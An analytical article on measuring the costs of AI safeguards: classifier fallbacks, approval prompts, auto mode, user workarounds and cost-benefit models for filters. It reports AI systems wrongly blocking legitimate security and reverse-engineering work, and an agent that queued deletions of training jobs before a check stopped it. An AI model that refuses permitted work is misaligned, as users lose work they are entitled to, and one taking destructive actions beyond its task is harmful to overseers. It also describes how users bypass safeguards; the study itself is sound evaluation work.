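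The change also made recorded fallbacks harder to compare over time. *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash* reports that Anthropic warned, through its ClaudeDevs account for developers, that visible safeguards would cause more false positives for a while. The count would therefore rise both because the filter would make more mistakes and because users would see interventions that had previously been hidden.

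In a reply to the statement, Soroush Fadaeimanesh says that testers couldn't know whether their evaluation results were comparable while the safeguard was silent. With visible fallbacks, they can sort results by the model that answered.

### What the complaints revealed

In other replies, one user reported that Fable 5 had suggested a security review and then triggered a block when it tried to carry it out. Another complained of having to stop the weaker model, switch back by hand and retry. A test should therefore include actions the agent proposes itself and the time users spend undoing a switch.

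Mike Famulare, a disease-modelling scientist, reported a fallback in Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* adds that a fallback can occur on the first turn. This may be because the classifiers also read files and memory, so a disease modeller's project could trigger them before the user types anything about biology. A test set of separate harmless questions would miss fallbacks triggered this way.

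The headline, however, presents a complaint as a rate. Anthropic's 5% figure does not measure how often a greeting triggers a fallback. Calculating that would require the number of sessions that began with a greeting and the number of those that fell back.

### How a low average hides heavy losses

An average over all sessions mostly reflects the commonest kinds of work. These invented figures for 100,000 sessions fit a rate of less than 5%:

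| Field | Sessions | Sessions with a fallback | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | 3,000 | 2,400 | 80% |
| Security | 2,000 | 1,000 | 50% |
| Everything else | 95,000 | 950 | 1% |
| All | 100,000 | 4,350 | 4.4% |

A biologist in this example would have a fallback in four sessions out of five. If an update then removed 85% of the biology fallbacks, the biologist's rate would drop from 80% to 12%, but the overall rate only from 4.4% to 2.3%. A field that makes up 4% of sessions could have a fallback in every session without raising the average above 5%.

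Outside tests of Fable 5 found similar extremes. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, charts fallback rates that varied between benchmarks and reached 100% on ProgramBench, a coding test. These rates are compatible with Anthropic's average because benchmarks don't sample ordinary sessions. But someone whose work resembled ProgramBench would have had little use of Fable 5 itself.

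Losses can also vary within a field. *Fable 5 Returns with Stricter Safeguards and Opus Fallbacks*, from the news site AInauten, reports that Fable 5 returned from a temporary suspension with stricter filters for coding and security, and that it scored about 10 points lower on one benchmark than in June. Scores fell most on tasks that involved monitoring how software behaves and were more stable on those that involved connecting systems. The report is second-hand and doesn't establish that the filters caused the whole drop, but the uneven pattern is a reason to report results by type of task.

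People who protect computer systems may be among those who lose most from false positives, because their requests resemble an attacker's. Vaughan (2026) cites a benchmark of 2,390 tasks in which refusals were 2.72 times as common for defensive tasks as for neutral ones. The refusal rate was 43.8% for tasks that involved making a system harder to attack.

A company that wants to find such losses has to sample each field separately. In the invented example, a random sample of 500 sessions would include about 10 on security, too few for a useful estimate. If half of those 10 had a fallback, the Wilson interval for the field would run from 24% to 76%. With 200 security sessions, half of them with a fallback, it would run from 43% to 57%.

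Anthropic's help page compares false positives across fields but doesn't give the rates. As of September 2026, they were rarest in biology, attempts to copy the model, and the development of advanced AI models, which implies that they were more common in security. Anthropic tells users to expect "high fallback rates" in security, although Fable models can help with routine security tasks.

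## Measuring how often users work around filters

Users who keep running into a filter don't always report its mistakes. Some turn the filter off, and others take the work elsewhere. A *workaround* is anything users do to avoid a filter's friction, meaning the time and effort it costs them, whether or not the filter was right to act. An evaluator can count workarounds without recording how anyone got past a filter:

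| Workaround | What to count | Out of |
|---|---|---|
| Switching the safeguard off | Sessions that start without it | All sessions |
| Adding a broad exception | Users with a rule that exempts a whole class of actions | Active users |
| Overriding a block | Blocks that the user overrode | All blocks |
| Approving without reading | Planted dangerous requests that users approved | All planted requests |
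| Moving to another model or an unapproved tool | Users who take that kind of work elsewhere after a block | Users who had a block |

The workaround rate can differ greatly depending on whether it is calculated per session or per user. If 10% of the web shop's programmers run half of all sessions and always switch the safeguard off, while the other 90% never touch the setting, the rate is 50% of sessions but only 10% of programmers.

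### Approval prompts in coding agents

In its manual mode, Claude Code stops and asks the user before it runs certain commands. In August 2026, while explaining why its automatic check, auto mode, would replace these prompts by default, Anthropic published figures on how users respond to them:

| Measure | Share |
|---|---|
| Permission prompts that users approved | 97% |
| Interactive sessions that started with prompts bypassed | 25% |
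| Active command-line users who had written a rule allowing some shell commands | 49.5% |
| Users who had ever bypassed prompts or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands | 62% |

The 97% approval rate doesn't show that users approve without reading. Most commands are safe, so a careful reviewer would also approve nearly all of them. OpenAI's automatic reviewer approved about 99% of the actions it checked. The rejection rate doesn't show how careful users are either. If one prompt in 1,000 is dangerous, and users stop 14% of those while rejecting 3% of all prompts, only about one rejection in 210 stops a dangerous command.

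Anthropic has somewhat better evidence that users approve permission requests out of habit. The same kind of user who rejects 3% of these requests rejects 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. But a plan also contains more to disagree with, so attention doesn't explain the whole gap.

The 62% includes anyone who has used either option even once. The 25% better reflects how much work currently runs without prompts, though some of those sessions may have run on isolated machines where the agent could do little damage.

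The share of users with a hand-written rule was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. A rule stays in the settings file until someone deletes it, so this share can keep rising even if users write fewer new rules each week. Anthropic adds that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as broad. It isn't clear what these are percentages of. If they are percentages of all active users, almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote a broad one. If they are percentages of users with rules, about 24% of active users have a broad rule.

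Trębacz and colleagues found the same habit at OpenAI, where "a sizable minority" of internal users allowed every command beginning with `python`, but they don't give the number. They describe such rules as one response to frustrating restrictions, along with switching to full access and approving commands without understanding them. People at an AI company presumably know more than most about the risks, so ignorance is unlikely to explain all of this.

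Users can turn on automatic approval and still oversee an agent. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often than others but also interrupted the agent more often. They may have switched from approving each step to watching the work, so a study that counts bypassed sessions should also count interruptions. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) notes that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving rather than trust, which is a problem for software that learns what to allow from past approvals.

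### A planted dangerous command

Testing whether people read what they approve requires showing them a request they should refuse. Anthropic did this with 1,053 professional testers hired through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never ran even if approved.

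Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode. The published totals are enough to fill in the whole comparison:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers blocked 13.6% of the dangerous commands (95% interval 11.6% to 15.8%), and auto mode blocked 89.0%. Using both would have blocked only 89.6%, because the testers caught six commands that auto mode missed.

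The testers also blocked fewer dangerous commands as sessions grew longer, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but careless testers may also be overrepresented among those who reached 50 prompts, because approving everything without reading is faster. Anthropic could rule this out by giving every tester the same number of prompts and placing the dangerous one at random.

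The 13.6% figure may not apply to ordinary users. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than someone whose files were at stake. But people who know they are being watched may take more care than usual.

Some testers may also have read the command and failed to understand it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) notes that prompts usually show a command rather than what it will do to the user's files. Approving `python3 setup.py`, for example, permits whatever the script contains. The paper examined 290 reports about agents and files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. Automatic approval contributed to 80 of those 105 and uninformative prompts to 31, so at least six involved both. The reports cover only cases where something went wrong, so they can't show how often automatic approval or uninformative prompts lead to harm. A study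 with planted commands could separate carelessness from confusion by asking testers, right after they approve a command, what it would have done.

### Friction is not the same as a wrong edit

A permission prompt delays an agent's command, but if the user approves, the command runs exactly as written. Anthropic's figures therefore measure how people respond to interruptions rather than to filters that damage their work. According to Anthropic, the payroll company Gusto adopted auto mode because engineers tired of prompts were moving towards bypassing them altogether. A filter that silently breaks a settings file might lead to far fewer workarounds, because users wouldn't know it had acted.

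False positives also cause friction, since each one interrupts someone. A bypass rate combines the two effects, and separating them requires either knowing the reason for each bypass or running an experiment. Researchers have collected such reasons for two older kinds of safeguard.

#### Overrides of secret scanners

Rahman, Imtiaz and colleagues (2022), in *Why secret detection tools are not enough*, studied a tool at a US software company that blocks programmers from uploading code if it appears to contain a password or key. Over a year, programmers responded to about 142,000 warnings:

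| Response | Share of warnings |
|---|---|
| Removed the suspected secret | 26.2% |
| Abandoned the upload | 22.4% |
| Overrode the block once | 44.2% |
| Suppressed the warning permanently | 7.2% |

Programmers overrode 51.4% of the warnings. The researchers then surveyed people who had done so in the previous week, and 113 replied. Of these, 50 said the string wasn't a real credential, and seven said the tool had stopped them for something already in the code, which it was supposed to ignore. Another 41 said the credential was real. The other 15 answered in their own words, and 11 also described a fault in the tool.

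By this count, the tool's errors explain 50% to 60% of the overrides. People who overrode a correct warning mentioned deadlines, credentials that protected nothing important, and the difficulty of removing a secret from a project's history. Users would therefore have overridden even a tool that made no mistakes, perhaps 40% to 50% as often as they overrode this one.

The survey is limited because programmers have a motive to call an inconvenient warning false, and only a quarter of those invited replied. The researchers made the survey anonymous after people in pilot surveys worried about being blamed. The survey also couldn't reach people who obeyed a wrong warning by deleting a harmless string or giving up on the upload, who lose work without leaving a workaround to count.

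Obeying the tool also evidently took some persistence. In the usage data, programmers who removed a suspected secret needed 6.6 upload attempts on average, compared with 2.6 for those who overrode the block once, though a few extreme cases inflate these averages. Overrides by 20% of the programmers who had received a warning accounted for 85% of the suspected secrets that got through, so a company with a similar pattern could learn a lot by talking to a few teams.

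Users' reasons for overriding a filter are easy to collect at the time of the override. GitHub (2022) describes a similar block that programmers can override by marking the string as a false positive, a test case or a real secret to fix later. Where a colleague must approve the override, GitHub (2024) also reports the number of requests and the average time to review them. The reasons help estimate how many blocks were wrong, and the review time measures part of the friction.

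#### Overrides of medical alerts

Hospital software warns doctors when a prescription looks dangerous, and researchers have studied for decades how often doctors override these warnings. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviews 23 studies in which average override rates ranged from 46.2% to 96.2%. In many of these studies, pharmacists or physicians checked the patient's records afterwards to judge whether the override was appropriate, rather than relying on the doctor's own explanation.

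One of the studies, by Nanji and colleagues, shows why that check is necessary. The last column multiplies the override rate by the share of overrides that the reviewers found inappropriate:

| Alert about | Overridden | Overrides judged appropriate | Alerts overridden inappropriately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug allergies | 77.4% | 92% | 6% |
| Kidney function | 78.0% | 12% | 69% |
| Interactions between drugs | 60.2% | 12% | 53% |
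| Duplicate drugs | 28.6% | 82% | 5% |

Doctors overrode allergy and kidney alerts almost equally often, but they were usually right to override the allergy alerts and usually wrong to override the kidney alerts. A hospital that looked only at override rates would have missed that the allergy alerts needed to fire less often and that doctors needed to pay more attention to the kidney alerts.

An override can be appropriate even when the alert was correct. A doctor may override a drug alert about a real risk because the patient has tolerated the drug before, or because the doctor plans to monitor the patient closely. Users of agents may likewise override a correct edit because they need the hidden detail for their task, so reviewers should count such overrides separately from false positives.

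*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* warns that false positives can also make overriding alerts a habit, so that doctors miss real dangers. Fatigue from one type of alert may spread to others, according to *Clinical Decision Support Systems for Drug Allergy Checking*. That paper also cites a study of two medical centres where overrides of allergy alerts rose from 83.3% in 2004 to 87.6% in 2013. If users of agents form similar habits, their bypass rate may stay high for some time after a company fixes its filter.

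### An experiment that would separate the causes

A company that improves its filter can release the new version to some teams before others. Suppose the web shop's group has 30 teams of programmers and splits them at random into three sets of ten. The first set gets a filter with half as many false positives. The second keeps the old filter but can undo an edit in ten seconds instead of five minutes. The third gets neither change until later.

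| Change | Bypassed sessions before | Bypassed sessions after | Fall beyond the waiting group, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as many false positives | 24% | 15% | 7 |
| Faster way to undo an edit | 24% | 19% | 3 |
| None yet | 24% | 22% | |

In this invented result, making the filter more accurate helps more than making its edits easier to undo. Some of the 7 points still reflect friction, because fewer false positives also mean fewer interruptions. The company should assign whole teams to each condition, since colleagues copy each other's habits, and it should treat the sample size as 30 teams rather than thousands of sessions.

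If no group of users gets the change later than the rest, the company could compare bypass rates before and after the change, but this is riskier because an existing trend could hide the effect. Use of hand-written rules in Claude Code was rising by 5 percentage points every five weeks, so a five-week comparison could make a helpful update look useless.

Past updates can also help show why users work around filters. Anthropic's new biology classifier cut fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests, so a later drop in workarounds among biologists would suggest that false positives had been a cause. Sandboxing tests the effect of friction, because it removes permission prompts without correcting any wrong edits. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites Anthropic's figure that sandboxing cut these prompts by 84% in Claude Code. If users then bypassed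 the remaining prompts less often, friction was probably a reason they had bypassed prompts before.

### Why careful people go around safeguards

Research on office security suggests that people work around rules because following them is a burden, though companies often blame carelessness. For *The Compliance Budget* (2008), Beautement, Sasse and Wonham interviewed 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or didn't follow security rules. They concluded that employees weigh the burden each rule places on them against its benefits. In their account, people comply up to a certain point, after which compliance falls off. An employer can use this *compliance budget* for the rules that matter most, or waste it on trivial ones.

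The total burden of all safeguards therefore matters, as well as the burden of each one. A programmer who has already dealt with 40 permission prompts and two password requests may switch off a masking filter at its first mistake. An evaluator who studied only the masking filter would blame it for the whole reaction. Recording the total time each user spends on all safeguards would be more accurate. The budget is a metaphor based on a few interviews, though, and it doesn't predict how many prompts a person will tolerate.

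*Learning from "Shadow Security"* (Kirlappos, Parkin and Sasse, 2014), a larger study based on 118 interviews at a multinational company, found much the same. All the employees understood that the information they handled was important, and 108 said they took active steps to protect it. But 47 described security rules that slowed their work, 53 said that security measures had blocked it, and 43 had used unofficial practices in response. The researchers call these practices *shadow security* because the employees were often still trying to be safe. For example, an employee without an encrypted memory stick used an ordinary one and deleted the files afterwards.

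The counts come from volunteers who answered a company newsletter, so they aren't rates for the whole workforce. The interviewers didn't press anyone to admit to breaking rules, and some participants probably didn't mention doing so. Eight participants said the company had ignored the problems they reported. Kirlappos and colleagues warn that a lack of complaints doesn't prove that a safeguard works, and this also applies to a filter whose users have stopped reporting its mistakes.

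The percentages from hospitals and secret scanners don't carry over to agents. A doctor or programmer sees each warning and usually has more information about the case than the software does. An agent may trigger hundreds of prompts in one session, and its filters may edit text that no person ever sees. Evaluators can still borrow the practice of asking for a reason at each override and having someone else check a sample.

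### Moving to another model

Users can't switch off a classifier that runs on a provider's servers, but they can apply for an exemption, accept a weaker model or take their work elsewhere. In autumn 2026, some people left who had used agents for *reverse engineering* (working out how a finished program or device functions).

Koebler (2026) reported in *'Reverse Engineer Anything'*, published by the news site 404 Media on 10 November, that filters were stopping people from reviving abandoned gadgets or removing ads from their televisions. Some Claude Code users ran into safety checks, and some Codex users received warnings or lost their accounts. People doing this work suggested that they were moving to models that wouldn't block them, and Koebler expects the work to shift to *open-weight* models, which users can download and run themselves.

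Tarun Gogineni, an engineer at OpenAI, responded to the complaints by saying the blocks were "mostly accidental and a result of difficult decision boundaries". Gogineni added that OpenAI doesn't prohibit reverse engineering with Codex and was fixing the problem. If Gogineni is right, most of the blocks on Codex were false positives, and the moves that followed are more direct evidence about wrong blocks than any figure on permission prompts.

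The case of Claude Code is less clear. KIberblick's *Coding-Agenten bremsen Reverse Engineering aus* (2026) found no formal ban, but notes that Anthropic lists searching compiled programs for weaknesses among the tasks its classifiers catch. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic confirms new Claude Code limits to prevent game cloning* reports another restriction, this one meant to prevent game cloning. A more accurate classifier wouldn't bring back users who left because of these policies.

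*Codex and Claude users hit blocks on reverse engineering* describes another reason for working around filters. Matt Brown, a security researcher who is buying hardware to run models himself, complains that the large companies' rules "will randomly change without warning on the same model". A low false-positive rate wouldn't satisfy a user who needs to know that tomorrow's work won't be blocked.

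In ./techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), an engineer asked Claude Code to look for security problems in his own product. It found one, but then a safeguard interrupted the work. He could have applied for an exemption, but he objected to waiting several working days, showing an identity document and giving up exemptions from data storage. He finished the repair with GLM 5.3, an open-weight model. He worked around the safeguard both because it blocked legitimate work and because he found the official remedy too much trouble.

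These reports prove that some people move, but they don't measure how many. OpenAI hasn't disclosed how many accounts it restricted. Other causes can also be mistaken for the effect of filters. Koebler mentions that Decomp.wtf, a site for reverse engineering games, shut down in the same period, but its author attributed the closure to objections from others in the field, not to pressure from an AI company.

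Many classifiers score each request and block those above a threshold. A provider could estimate how many users leave because of a block by comparing users whose requests scored just above the threshold with users whose requests scored just below it. The two groups' requests closely resemble each other, whereas blocked users as a whole do different kinds of work from everyone else. Suppose 8% of 2,000 users with a security request just below the threshold sent no more security work in the next 30 days, compared with 14% of 2,000 users just above it. Then about 6% of the users just above the threshold left because of the block, with a 95% interval from roughly 4% to 8%. Reviewers could judge which blocks were wrong and compare departure rates after wrong and correct blocks.

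The provider still wouldn't know whether those users had moved to another model or abandoned the work. An employer could ask staff in an anonymous survey which tools they used after a block and whether they finished the task.

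## How measured costs affect the adoption of safeguards

A company that knows how often its filter wrongly stops work can estimate what those stops cost and compare that with the harm the filter prevents. Suppose a web shop's agents take 10,000 actions, and the filter wrongly stops five of them. Each false stop takes a programmer 10 minutes to sort out, at $1.50 a minute, so the false stops cost the shop $75.

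Suppose also that 1 action in 100,000 is harmful and that the filter catches 90% of these. It then stops 0.09 harmful actions in every 10,000, on average. Dividing the cost by this number gives the damage at which the filter breaks even:

break-even damage = cost of the filter / harmful actions stopped = $75 / 0.09 = $833

If a harmful action does more than $833 of damage on average, the filter is worth its cost.

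### What moves the break-even point

Each row below changes one input and keeps the others as they were:

| Change | Cost per 10,000 actions | Harmful actions stopped | Break-even damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $75 | 0.09 | $833 |
| 1 false stop | $15 | 0.09 | $167 |
| 40 false stops | $600 | 0.09 | $6,667 |
| 30 minutes per false stop | $225 | 0.09 | $2,500 |
| $20 of extra tokens | $95 | 0.09 | $1,056 |
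| Half a second of waiting per action | $200 | 0.09 | $2,222 |
| 50% of harmful actions caught | $75 | 0.05 | $1,500 |
| 99% of harmful actions caught | $75 | 0.099 | $758 |
| 1 action in 10,000 harmful | $75 | 0.9 | $83 |
| 1 action in 1,000,000 harmful | $75 | 0.009 | $8,333 |

Delay is easy to overlook. Half a second per action adds up to 83 minutes over about 10,000 actions. That is a bigger loss than the false stops if a programmer sits and waits, but it hardly matters if the agent runs overnight.

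Forty false stops correspond to the 0.4% rate that Anthropic measured for auto mode. The table assumes that a person must handle each one, but agents often find another way by themselves. If only one false stop in ten needed a person, the cost would fall to $60 and the break-even damage to $667. Improving how agents recover from false stops can therefore be as valuable as improving detection.

Raising a filter's recall from 90% to 99% hardly changes the break-even point, which is the damage a harmful action must cause for the filter to be worth its cost. The frequency of harmful actions matters far more, and few companies can measure it. If the shop has seen no harmful actions in 300,000, then by the rule of three the rate is probably below 1 in 100,000, but it may be far lower. The shop's break-even damage could therefore be $833 or many times that.

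The average damage from a harmful action is also hard to estimate, because a few incidents may account for most of the total. If 99 harmful actions in 100 cost $100 each and the other costs $1 million, the average is about $10,100, but a company that has seen only a dozen incidents will probably estimate it at $100. Anthropic describes a near miss that could have been expensive. During a long session, its own agent tried to shut down programs across about 2,000 groups of running software and queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of chips. Auto mode flagged the commands before they ran.

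### How workarounds reduce the benefit

Now suppose a quarter of the work no longer passes through the filter. The effect depends on which quarter it is:

| Work that avoids the filter | Cost | Harmful actions prevented | Break-even damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $75 | 0.09 | $833 |
| A random quarter | $56 | 0.068 | $833 |
| A quarter with half of the harmful actions | $56 | 0.045 | $1,250 |
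| A quarter that moves to a tool with three times the risk | $56 | 0.018 | $3,214 |

If a random quarter of users switch a filter off, its costs and benefits shrink by the same proportion. The break-even point does not change, but the filter prevents less harm. In practice, the people who switch it off may well be those who do the riskiest work.

The last row is the worst because users who switch to an unapproved tool cause harm that would not have occurred without the filter. If that tool were about 3.7 times as risky as the unfiltered agent, the filter would cause as much harm as it prevented, so it would not be justified however much damage each incident did.

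### Who bears which cost

The calculation so far adds up everyone's losses, but no single party bears them all. A false stop wastes the user's time. A harmful action may expose the model provider to legal claims, while much of the damage falls on third parties such as Dana Reyes, the customer whose data leaks.

Each party would therefore choose a different threshold, the probability of harm above which the filter stops an action. If a false stop costs a party *c* and a harmful action costs it *d*, that party does best with this threshold:

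threshold = *c* / (*c* + *d*)

With invented but plausible figures, the thresholds differ widely:

| Party | Cost of a false stop | Cost of a harmful action | Preferred threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | $15 | $500 | 2.9% |
| Provider | $1 | $1,500 | 0.07% |
| Third party | $0 | $3,000 | 0% |
| All together | $16 | $5,000 | 0.32% |

The user would let through an action with a 2% chance of harm, while the provider would stop one with a 0.1% chance. Dana would stop every action because she loses nothing when the shop's programmers wait.

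Contracts can change these positions. According to Salesforce's *Agentforce Privacy FAQ* (2025), the customer "assumes all responsibility" for what its agents produce. OpenAI's terms for its security professionals programme require customers to pay for third-party claims that arise from use in breach of those terms, without the usual limits on their liability. If such clauses cut the provider's share of the damage from $1,500 to $50, its preferred threshold would rise to 2%, close to the user's. Dana, who signed neither contract, would still lose the same amount.

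Competition also pushes providers towards looser filters. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5's standing fell significantly in independent tests that counted refusals as failures. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of its safety interventions. If each false stop cost the provider $5 in lost business instead of $1, its threshold would be 0.33%, almost exactly the combined threshold, but competition could loosen the filter further.

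A more dangerous model has the opposite effect, because it raises *d*. Kelly points out in *Claude Fable 5.1* that OpenAI tightened its safeguards the same week in September 2026 that Anthropic loosened some of its own. OpenAI was releasing Astra, the first model it had placed in its highest category of cybersecurity risk, and expected the safeguards to cause "more friction than we ultimately intend".

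### Salesforce turns off masking for agents

Salesforce, which sells customer-management software, dropped a data-masking filter because it hampered AI agents. According to the company's *LLM Data Masking*, masking slowed agents on Agentforce, its agent-building platform, and interfered with how they planned and acted. Many customers also reported less accurate answers.

Salesforce says only that it made the decision "last year". That was probably 2024, because the same article lists hosted Anthropic models as coming soon, and the privacy FAQ of June 2025 already describes them.

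The change covered both kinds of masking that Salesforce uses. One searches for patterns such as social security numbers, and the other hides database fields that a company has marked as sensitive. The change applied only to agents, so features that draft replies or summarise records and prompt templates that run outside Agentforce kept their masking.

Nothing replaced masking directly. Salesforce points to agreements that stop model providers from keeping customer data or training on it, and to controls on what an agent can access. The agreements are no substitute for masking, since Salesforce used the two together. Its *Explore Large Language Model Data Masking* advises companies that they may want to hide sensitive data from a model even with such an agreement. The hosted Anthropic models come closer to a replacement because, although they can read a customer's name, the data stays within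 Salesforce's secure network and doesn't reach Anthropic.

Salesforce's stated reason is plausible. The company gives the example of an agent that has to look up a customer's record and list similar accounts, which it can't do without the details it needs to compare. In the masking experiments described earlier, the largest losses also came when a model had to combine facts from supplied documents. But Salesforce published no figures for accuracy or delay, so nobody outside the company can work out whether the filter's benefits outweighed the harm to performance.

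Less drastic changes might have been enough. The training page describes two failures of masking. In one, the model can't help a user download the Amazon app because the filter has masked "Amazon" as a company name. A narrower policy would fix this. In the other, the filter mistakes a 10-digit order number for a phone number, which a better detector would fix.

Salesforce also describes restoring the original details only in the response the user sees. If its agents' tool calls still contained placeholders, those alone would have caused many lookups to fail. LangChain's component for agents avoids this problem by restoring the real value before the tool runs.

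Other companies leave the choice to their customers. ServiceNow offers masking for its agents, and its *User data usage policy for Now Assist* warns that masking may make responses less accurate. UiPath supports masking for agents but leaves it off by default, and limits each customer to 200 requests per minute that contain personal data. LivePerson (2025) lets customers turn masking on for individual prompts and advises them to test thoroughly. Leaving the choice to customers makes sense if their break-even points differ, as a hospital's and a shoe shop's surely do.

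### Auto mode becomes the default

Anthropic replaced a costly safeguard with a cheaper one. On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. A week earlier, Anthropic had stopped charging users on those plans and the Ultra plan for the tokens that auto mode's classifier uses. The charge had given users a small reason to turn off a check that partly protected other people.

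Auto mode remained optional for larger customers while their administrators reviewed the change. Anthropic planned to make it the default for these customers within about a month, but in an update on 22 October the company was still promising to email Enterprise administrators before doing so.

Under the break-even model, the old approval prompts were a poor bargain. Suppose 700 of 10,000 actions trigger a prompt, roughly the share that OpenAI's reviewer checks, and each prompt takes 10 seconds to answer. Answering them all costs $175. At the 13.6% detection rate from Anthropic's test with planted commands, the prompts break even if each harmful action does about $12,900 of damage. Auto mode has a detection rate of 89% and makes 40 false stops, four of which need a person, so it breaks even at about $670.

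For users who had already bypassed the prompts, auto mode adds friction, and the new default doesn't reach all of them. Anyone who had chosen another default may be asked once whether to switch, and a setting fixed by an administrator stays in force. But in auto mode, the software ignores rules that would let the agent run arbitrary code, so an old broad exception no longer defeats the check.

Anthropic reports that auto mode users on Team and Enterprise plans produce about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to code. This is a correlation, since users chose auto mode themselves and those who already relied heavily on agents had the most to gain from it. Auto mode users may also have split their work into smaller pull requests. Anthropic could get better evidence by comparing users whose default changed in August with similar users whose default didn't, adjusting for any existing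 difference in trends between the two groups.

The decision would hold even if the real gain were much smaller than 25%. If a programmer's agents take 1,000 actions a day, the five false stops per 10,000 actions in the first example cost $7.50 a day. Eight hours of the programmer's time cost $720, so a gain of just over 1% would cover the cost of the false stops.

Anthropic also compared live sessions that its safety systems had flagged, using a model to grade the harm. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleted rows in a live database, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. These percentages don't account for how often sessions in each mode were flagged. If the systems flagged 1 in 1,000 manual sessions but 3 in 1,000 auto mode sessions, serious harm would be slightly more common in auto mode, at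 7.2 per 100,000 sessions compared with 6.3 in manual mode.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked auto mode with synthetic examples. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, and the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic doesn't report how this change affected false positives. If it raised their cost by more than about 6%, it also raised the break-even damage.

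### Verified access for security professionals

Providers can also loosen a filter only for people they have checked. A request to find weaknesses in a program may come from its owner or from an attacker. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) acknowledges that restrictions have caused friction for people acting in good faith. OpenAI piloted its Trusted Access programme in February 2026 and by April was expanding it to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams (*Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense*, 2026).

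Verification works by reducing the share of requests that are harmful. Suppose a classifier wrongly stops 10% of legitimate security requests and catches 90% of harmful ones. In 10,000 requests, it makes about 1,000 false stops, which cost $15,000 if each wastes 10 minutes at $90 an hour. If 1 request in 1,000 is harmful, the classifier stops nine harmful requests and breaks even if each would have caused about $1,700 of damage. If verification reduces the harmful share to 1 in 100,000, the break-even damage rises to about $170,000 per harmful request.

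Anthropic and OpenAI both have a basic tier for individuals and stronger tiers for organisations. Anthropic's rules are in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, and OpenAI describes its own under the name Daybreak. These are the terms for an individual on the basic tier:

| | Anthropic: Defense Access | OpenAI: Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Photo ID and possibly a live selfie | Identity check |
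| Other conditions | Paid plan, and Anthropic keeps the user's data | Paid plan and a physical security key |
| Target for a decision | Two days | None given |
| Fewer blocks on the strongest model in the programme? | Yes, on Claude Mythos 5.2 | No, GPT-6.2 Astra keeps its standard safeguards |

The last row matters because an individual can complete all of OpenAI's checks and still see no fewer false positives on its best general model. OpenAI reserves that reduction for Daybreak Red, which individuals can't apply for directly. Both companies warn that approved users may still have legitimate work blocked.

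Organisations wait longer for broader access. Anthropic aims to decide within two weeks on access to its middle tier, which is for teams that carry out authorised attacks, but high demand has slowed reviews. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, according to an earlier version of the rules that Anthropic published in October.

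Applying for verification may not be worth the trouble for people who rarely do security work. If an application takes an hour, it costs $90, the same as six false stops of 10 minutes each. If verification removes all false stops, a security specialist who has two a day recovers that cost in three days, while a programmer who has one every two months needs a year. The engineer behind ./techtipsy had run into such blocks before and switched to another model rather than apply. Even a two-day wait can be too long for someone in the middle of a repair.

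Identity checks produce false positives too. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a user on OpenAI's forum reports passing the identity check but still being told that the account was ineligible or the identity unverified. Anthropic had approved the same person immediately. The error was the only thing stopping the user from moving from Claude Code to Codex, so OpenAI lost a customer, at least for a time.

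OpenAI says that its support staff can't override a failed verification and that the programme isn't available in every region. It also removed some individual users' access after its own technical error and asked them to reapply, with no guarantee of approval. Neither company appears to publish how many legitimate applicants it refuses. Without that number, relying on the fall in false positives among approved users overstates how much the programme helps security professionals as a whole.

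### When friction is an excuse

There seems to be no survey of how many organisations have removed, loosened or refused a safeguard because of its cost. The closest figure comes from a Salesforce survey of more than 2,000 IT security leaders, reported in MarTech's *Salesforce announces initiatives to bring trust and governance to AI agents*, in which 55% weren't fully confident that they had the right guardrails to deploy agents. This suggests that a lack of safeguards can also hold back the adoption of agents, though Salesforce sells guardrails and so has an interest in the result.

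A sceptic can argue that companies complain about friction because they want to drop protection anyway. Removing a filter makes a product faster and cheaper, and the company keeps those gains. Any harm comes later, and much of it falls on people like Dana. Users notice when a filter stops something by mistake but not when it prevents a leak, so a company can collect many sincere complaints about a filter that does far more good than harm.

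This argument is strong against a company that offers only complaints. It is weaker when the company has measured the loss and checked what the looser version lets through. The changes described so far differ considerably on both points:

| Change | Evidence that the old safeguard was costly | Evidence about harm after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Salesforce turns off masking for agents | Customer reports, without figures | None published |
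| Anthropic narrows its biology classifier | About 85% fewer fallbacks in its own tests | The company checked that the classifier still generally caught harmful requests |
| Anthropic replaces approval prompts | Usage data and the test with planted commands | Auto mode stopped far more commands in the same test |

None of this shows that Salesforce acted in bad faith. Masking does degrade agents' work, and hosting models inside its own network gives real protection. But customers have to trust Salesforce about how much masking degrades that work, and those who would have accepted slower or less accurate agents in return for masking didn't get that choice.

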